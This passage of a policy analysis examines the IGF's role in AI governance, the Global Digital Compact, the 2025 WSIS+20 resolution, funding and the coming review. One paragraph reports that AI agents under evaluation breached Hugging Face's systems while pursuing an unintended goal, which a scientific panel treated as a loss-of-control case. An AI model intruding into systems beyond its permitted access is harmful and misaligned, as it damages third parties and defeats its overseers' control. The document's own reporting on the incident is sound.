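One likely reason governments did not attach the Dialogue to the IGF is that the forum might not have continued. Its ten-year mandate was due to end in 2025, and the General Assembly did not make it permanent until that December, four months after choosing the meetings that would host the Dialogue in 2026 and 2027. Location probably mattered too, because the IGF moves from country to country, whereas the Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York, where most states already have diplomats. Rivalry within the UN may also have played a part,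 since Oweke describes agencies lobbying governments to strengthen their own mandates, and the ITU already had a large summit on AI. The IGF's mandate is now permanent, and governments have not chosen hosts for the Dialogue after 2027. To become one, the IGF would still have to meet in Geneva or New York or persuade governments to change the rule.

### The money

The financing request has had the weakest result. The co-facilitators removed the $100 million figure for the proposed Global Fund for AI in June 2024, and in the final text governments asked only for financing options that took account of a UN advisory body's proposal for such a fund. The Secretary-General has continued to promote the idea, calling at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 for a $3 billion fund to build basic capacity in developing countries.

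A request for options does not commit anyone to pay. The South Centre was still calling for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments in its statement to the Geneva Dialogue, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). For many of its members, the most useful promise in Objective 5 was help with computing power and skills, which is also the furthest from being fulfilled.

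### Does AI belong to internet governance?

The IGF's claim to address AI depends partly on whether AI falls within the Tunis definition of internet governance, which covers the shared rules and practices that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The answer differs between two cases.

Automated crawlers fetch web pages in bulk, and AI companies use them to collect training material and look up answers for users. Every request takes up some of a website's capacity, so the site of a small library or volunteer-run archive can slow down or fail when several crawlers arrive at once. The owner can publish a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force made the format a standard in 2022, but compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages. Better practice would need site owners,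 crawler operators, network companies and standards engineers to agree on how crawlers identify themselves and how much traffic is reasonable. Reaching that agreement is internet governance by any reading of the definition, and the IGF already brings these groups together. One of its early best practice forums dealt with spam, a similar problem in which some people's traffic burdens others.

Rules for training frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are different. Suppose a government required a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before training it further. The rule would apply to the developer and perhaps to the owner of the data centre, and it would work the same way even if none of the computers were connected to the internet. The engineers who manage domain names and routing have no special expertise in such tests. The Panel found that development is highly concentrated,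 so the rule would also bind very few companies. Such a rule would not become internet governance just because developers take much of their training data from the web and sell the finished model online, since the same reasoning would make banking part of internet governance.

Some problems concern both internet governance and the way AI models are built. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the incident, and warned in the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders. Internet governance covers how network operators detect and contain such an intrusion, but why the agents pursued a goal that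 their developers had not intended is a question about training. So the IGF has a good claim to part of AI policy, but a weak one to the rules on how companies build the most powerful models.

### The case for the IGF and the case for separate bodies

The IGF has worked on AI for several years under a broader view of its subject. Before governments negotiated the Compact, it set up its Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, which was to report to the 2023 annual meeting and gather the community's proposals for the Compact. According to the Internet Governance Forum, the network aimed "from the very start" to become the institutional home for global research, debate and recommendations on AI policy. It published reports in 2023 and 2024. By the 2025 meeting in Norway, governments had promised that role to another body. Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025) summarises a session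 at that meeting in which the network's members discussed what they could still contribute.

Supporters of a larger role for the IGF can point to this work, to the forum's mandate to identify emerging issues, and to Komaitis's 2024 warning about overstretched civil society groups. They can also argue that the IGF is more accessible. Anyone can register for it and propose a workshop, whereas Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open", with medium barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. In its input to the Dialogue, CCG Delhi, an Indian research centre, made the more modest request that the Panel and the Dialogue coordinate with the IGF, because AI and data governance are so closely linked.

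The UN's main argument for a separate Dialogue is that it lets every country take part in discussions of AI, which the UN says is a first. The argument is fair against the summits and clubs where rich countries discuss AI among themselves, but it does not favor the Dialogue over the IGF, which every country can also attend. The case for the Panel is much stronger, because the IGF has no standing body of scientists to assess evidence. Its policy network depends on whoever joins, and would have struggled to produce a report that governments treated as a common starting point.

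The best argument for the Dialogue is that governments can use it to reach agreement among themselves. The IGF's working methods do not aim at convergence, as auDA conceded in 2023. Yet the first Dialogue did not go much further. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a political space that cannot make binding decisions but, like the IGF, can set the global agenda. The Dialogue's advantage over the IGF will be slight unless the consultations before the 2027 review produce common understandings more specific than the four points from Geneva.

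The IGF still takes up AI. APC reports that the theme of the IGF's 2026 meeting is "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". The wording fits the division that governments made in the Compact fairly well, with the internet as the thing to be governed and AI as the context for governing it.

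## The IGF's part in carrying out the Compact

In the Compact's closing paragraphs, on implementation and review, governments mention the IGF as useful (paragraph 68) and invite it to contribute (paragraph 74), which it may decline to do. Neither paragraph sets the IGF a task, which in a UN text would include something to produce and often a deadline.

In paragraph 68, governments promised to build on the WSIS processes and the IGF, including its NRIs, as they carried out the Compact. A ministry could keep this promise by sending an official to its national forum once a year, and nobody has to report whether it did. Since governments had dropped the yearly policy track, they looked to the 2025 WSIS review to work out how the IGF could help in practice.

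*Follow-up and review action 13*, an entry in the UN's online map of the Compact's implementation, quotes paragraph 74, which is about the high-level review. In that paragraph, governments named the IGF as a source of input, along with the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which monitors WSIS for the UN, and the agencies that look after the WSIS "action lines" (fields of work). The IGF can therefore expect to be heard. But governments did not decide what form its input should take or who should speak for it, which is awkward for a forum that adopts no resolutions. The secretariat could submit a summary, or the chairs of the two steering bodies could write a letter, as they did in August 2024.

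In paragraph 72 of the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate the UN's digital work, which led to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York. Byron Holland worried that such an office could make parts of the IGF redundant. That seems overstated so far, because the office coordinates UN agencies while the IGF brings together people from outside them. But the office also supports follow-up to the Compact, so its staff may influence how much of the IGF's material reaches the review.

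### What the WSIS+20 review changed

The twenty-year review of WSIS (WSIS+20) gave the IGF more than the Compact had. It ended on 17 December 2025 with resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). In paragraph 99, governments made the IGF a permanent UN forum "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources". The forum no longer needs renewal every five or ten years, which removes the simplest way for it to end.

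Governments also asked the IGF to report yearly to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development on how it is improving its methods. In paragraph 100 they called on the IGF to report the outcomes of its meetings to relevant UN bodies, and on those bodies to take the outcomes "into account". The request to UN bodies is weak because an agency can meet it by reading the outcomes and changing nothing. Still, the IGF now has a recognised channel to the rest of the UN, which the Compact did not give it.

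The new text also slightly broadens the IGF's subject matter. Governments described the IGF as the primary platform for discussing internet governance "including emerging issues", and in paragraph 102 they wanted developing countries more involved in its discussions of emerging technologies. This gives the IGF a stronger basis for holding sessions on AI. But on AI governance, governments only noted what they had agreed in the Compact.

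Most of the work of aligning WSIS with the Compact went to UN agencies. The UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates them, had already matched the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS activities in a matrix. Governments asked it to turn the matrix into a joint road map for the Commission's 2026 session. The ITU, which runs the group's secretariat, lists this task in its *WSIS+20 Review*. The agencies in charge of the action lines must also draw up their own road maps, with possible targets and indicators, and report on them in 2027.

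The General Assembly draft of 3 December 2025 would have linked WSIS and the Compact more closely. The Commission would have assessed progress in aligning the two, and the Secretary-General's regular WSIS report would have covered the Compact as well. Both provisions had been removed by 11 December. The IGF therefore reports to a commission with no explicit duty to check the Compact, which the General Assembly will review separately.

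### How a governmental track became a dialogue

Nobody in the WSIS+20 negotiations opposed making the IGF permanent, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*. Governments argued instead about development funding and their own role, as they had in 2005. Russia, some governments from the Global South and others wanted a governmental track within the IGF that could negotiate recommendations, although the forum was designed to avoid negotiation.

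According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some governments saw the track as a way to address the unfinished work on enhanced cooperation. Others feared that it would weaken the IGF's multistakeholder character, although CADE points out that parliamentarians and other groups already have their own tracks. The comparison holds if ministers only talk to one another, but not if they negotiate, because parliamentarians at the IGF cannot commit their states. The demand also reflected a real grievance. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported concern among Group of 77 members that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly shape decisions affecting developing countries.

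The wording changed three times in two weeks: first between the 3 December draft and the General Assembly draft of 11 December, again in the draft of 13 December, and finally in the adopted resolution.

| | 3 December | 11 December | 13 December | Adopted, 17 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments at the IGF | No separate segment | "Considering a segment" for dialogue between governments and other groups | "Working on establishing a segment" for dialogue amongst governments, open to all | "A dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders" |
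| Description of the IGF | "Unique and global platform" | "Unique and global platform" | "Primary" platform | "Primary" platform |
| Proposal for IGF funding | Mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions | Mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions | No source named | No source named |
| The new UN digital office | "Welcome" | "Welcome" | "Note" | "Note" |

The 13 December draft came closest to what supporters of a governmental track wanted. In the final text, the president of the General Assembly replaced "segment", which suggests a fixed part of the programme, with "dialogue", which could be a single meeting. Paragraph 101 neither provides for negotiated recommendations nor rules them out, so governments can reopen the argument whenever the IGF plans its programme.

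The resolution nearly failed. The co-facilitators, the UN ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, opened the last round of talks on 9 December. Within two days, delegates had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets, which mark disputed wording. The co-facilitators then circulated a new version under the silence procedure. On 12 December several governments broke the silence by challenging 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Another compromise over the weekend also met opposition, and the Assembly president put together the final text overnight.

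The United States had indicated that it would probably call for a vote. According to CircleID, a group of leading American technology organisations wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. On 17 December the American delegate spoke last, distanced the United States from many paragraphs and did not ask for a vote. If the text had failed, the IGF's mandate would have expired that month with nothing to replace it, even though no government had objected to extending it.

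Outside organisations had good access to the early stages, and the first full draft received more than 100 written comments. The co-facilitators also set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board to pass outside views to governments. According to the IGF, the board's members came from the forum's advisory group and Leadership Panel, so the forum's community had a formal role in deciding the forum's future. But governments did not let the board into the final negotiations, even as a silent observer.

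### A permanent forum without a settled budget

In paragraph 103, governments called for a stronger secretariat and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly session that ended in September 2026. They agreed on the need for money but not on where it should come from. The reference to core UN funding was dropped between 11 and 13 December, leaving the Secretary-General free to suggest almost any arrangement.

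It is unclear whether he submitted the proposal before the session closed, but the UN was cutting its budget in any case. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about $270 million less than in 2025, and IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports a reduction of almost 19 per cent in staff posts. A forum asking for its first regular share of that budget would be competing with offices that were losing staff.

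Donors therefore still matter more than the new status. Ermert reported in *Internet Governance* that Germany's digital minister brought a contribution of one million euros to New York, equal to more than half of what the IGF project spent in 2025. At the 2025 rate of spending and without new contributions, the balance in the accounts that the IGF (2026) published would last about twenty months from the end of 2025. It would run out around September 2027, when the Assembly opens the session that includes the high-level review. That is too short a period of funding for planning the larger secretariat that governments asked for.

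### Sessions, road maps and recommendations

Since the Compact's adoption, the IGF and its regional counterparts have mainly discussed how to carry it out. In 2025 EuroDIG, the European forum on internet governance, held a workshop for NRIs within and beyond Europe. EuroDIG's *NRI Assembly* (2025) describes the aim as finding practical ways to turn the Compact's commitments into national and regional action, and sending recommendations to the IGF and the UN. Such recommendations would be evidence that the participants agreed, but not that any government had acted.

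The IGF's 2025 meeting in Norway included an open forum on the Compact. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* lists speakers including a manager from the UN refugee agency, an Egyptian judge and the head of Bangladesh's national forum. The accompanying report appears to be an automatic summary, so it is better evidence of who took part than of what they concluded. The list of speakers does show that the IGF can bring together people to discuss the Compact whom few intergovernmental meetings would put on one panel.

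The most direct attempt to give the IGF a role came in April 2026, when the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs held a two-day expert meeting at Finland's mission in New York. One purpose, according to the IGF (2026), was to consider how the forum could contribute to the Compact's commitments. The IGF's summary includes suggestions on which there was "broad convergence". The experts wanted the forum to make its outputs more useful to policymakers and contribute them to the Compact's follow-up. They thought it could connect multistakeholder and intergovernmental processes and help the UN merge overlapping events. They also suggested one-year trials of "policy labs", small groups that would produce short, practical papers on new issues without negotiating them.

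The experts preferred to hold the dialogue among governments by adapting existing events, such as the high-level track and the ministerial meetings that host countries hold the day before the IGF opens. Governments would help choose the topics, and other groups would remain involved. This is a sensible way to carry out paragraph 101 without dividing the forum. The invitation list included officials from the United States, Germany, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Egypt and Uganda, among others, but none from the governments of Russia, China or India. The experts' agreement therefore does not prove that the states most interested in a governmental track will accept an adapted ministerial meeting instead. The Nairobi meeting in December 2026 will be the IGF's first since the Assembly asked for the dialogue.

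The experts left the next steps to the secretariat, which was to consult the community on a fuller report and then prepare a work plan that set a timeline and named who was responsible for each part. They recommended keeping the Leadership Panel at least through 2026 and leaving later arrangements until after the change of Secretary-General.

There is more practical activity at national level, though on a small scale. *Global commitments, local action* (Masango and Chan, 2026), written by the head of the IGF secretariat and a senior official of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), proposes closer links between UNDP's country offices and the NRIs, now more than 180 in number. It gives three examples. UNDP took part in the process around the Mauritius forum, once helped to pay for The Gambia's, and hosts the one in Barbados. This kind of help can keep a forum going in a country with few donors.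 But all three examples involve support for discussion, and none describes a forum that got more people connected or changed a law.

The forums may have influence that has not been measured. For example, an official may hear about a problem at a national forum and fix it a year later without crediting the forum. The April experts recommended metrics that combine numbers with qualitative evidence. Until the IGF has such metrics, it can tell the UN how many people took part and what they discussed, but much less about what happened afterwards.

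### From a national forum to the high-level review

Suppose the national forum in Barbados recommends backup satellite links to keep rural clinics connected during a hurricane. A government official may be present when participants agree on this, but the government does not have to reply. The organisers can send their report to the IGF secretariat and propose a session at the yearly meeting, which the IGF does not have to accept. The idea will reach the IGF Messages only if it is included in a session report and then in the summary.

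Paragraph 100 of the resolution calls on the IGF to report its outcomes to UN bodies, and the agencies that receive them should take them into account. But if an outcome called for satellite links to clinics, for example, an agency could read it, decide that it has no money for the links and do nothing more without ignoring the resolution.

The firm obligations come at the end of the process, when the Secretary-General has to produce a progress report and the General Assembly has to hold the high-level review. Governments have also said that the review will draw on input from the IGF. But the Secretary-General's staff could leave the clinics out of the report, and diplomats could leave them out of any text they negotiate. Even if governments endorse the recommendation, Barbados will still have to decide whether to pay for the links, since a political declaration would not oblige it to.

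The organisers could take a shorter route by persuading their own health ministry to buy the equipment, or by asking the foreign ministry to raise the issue in New York, where a government can propose wording directly. UNDP hosts the forum in Barbados, so they could also take the idea to a UN agency with staff in the country. For a recommendation like this one, good contacts at home would probably help more than being included in the IGF Messages.

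### The timetable and scope of the review

The UN's implementation map set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for starting to collect data for the Secretary-General's progress report on the Compact. The president of the General Assembly is to appoint co-facilitators between September 2026 and September 2027. They will lead consultations among governments on how to run the review and decide what follows from the report. It was unclear in early December 2026 whether the president had appointed them, but the timetable leaves several more months. António Guterres proposed the Compact, but his successor, who takes office on 1 January 2027, will probably have to present the report.

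The co-facilitators will have to deal with a disagreement about the review's scope. A narrow review would check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues for a wider one that also examines arrangements outside the Compact. These include the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries led by China founded in July 2026, and Pax Silica, an American-led effort on the AI supply chain. Schoemaker, who works on digital policy at a UN University research centre, points out that such groups choose their own members. Countries with little to trade must join on others' terms or stay out, and the UN is the only place where they can assess all these arrangements together.

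The fairness argument for a wide review is good, but governments would find such a review much harder to agree on. They almost failed to agree on the WSIS+20 resolution, even though it mostly repeated what they had already accepted elsewhere. Members of outside groups may also see no reason to let the General Assembly assess them, particularly the United States, which objects even to the UN's own AI panel. A narrow review is less ambitious, but governments would find it harder to avoid questions about whether they had kept specific promises.

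Schoemaker also suggests peer review, in which governments examine one another's records, as they already do for human rights in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. A government would have to explain itself in public, which no step on the route from Barbados requires, though the Compact would still not be binding. National forums could supply evidence on their own countries for other governments to use.

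A narrow review has one clear advantage for the IGF. Supporting the forum is among the Compact's promises, so its funding would be a natural subject for the progress report. In a wide review, the IGF could contribute evidence on many more topics, but it would have to compete for delegates' attention with AI, data, cybersecurity and the supply of computer chips.
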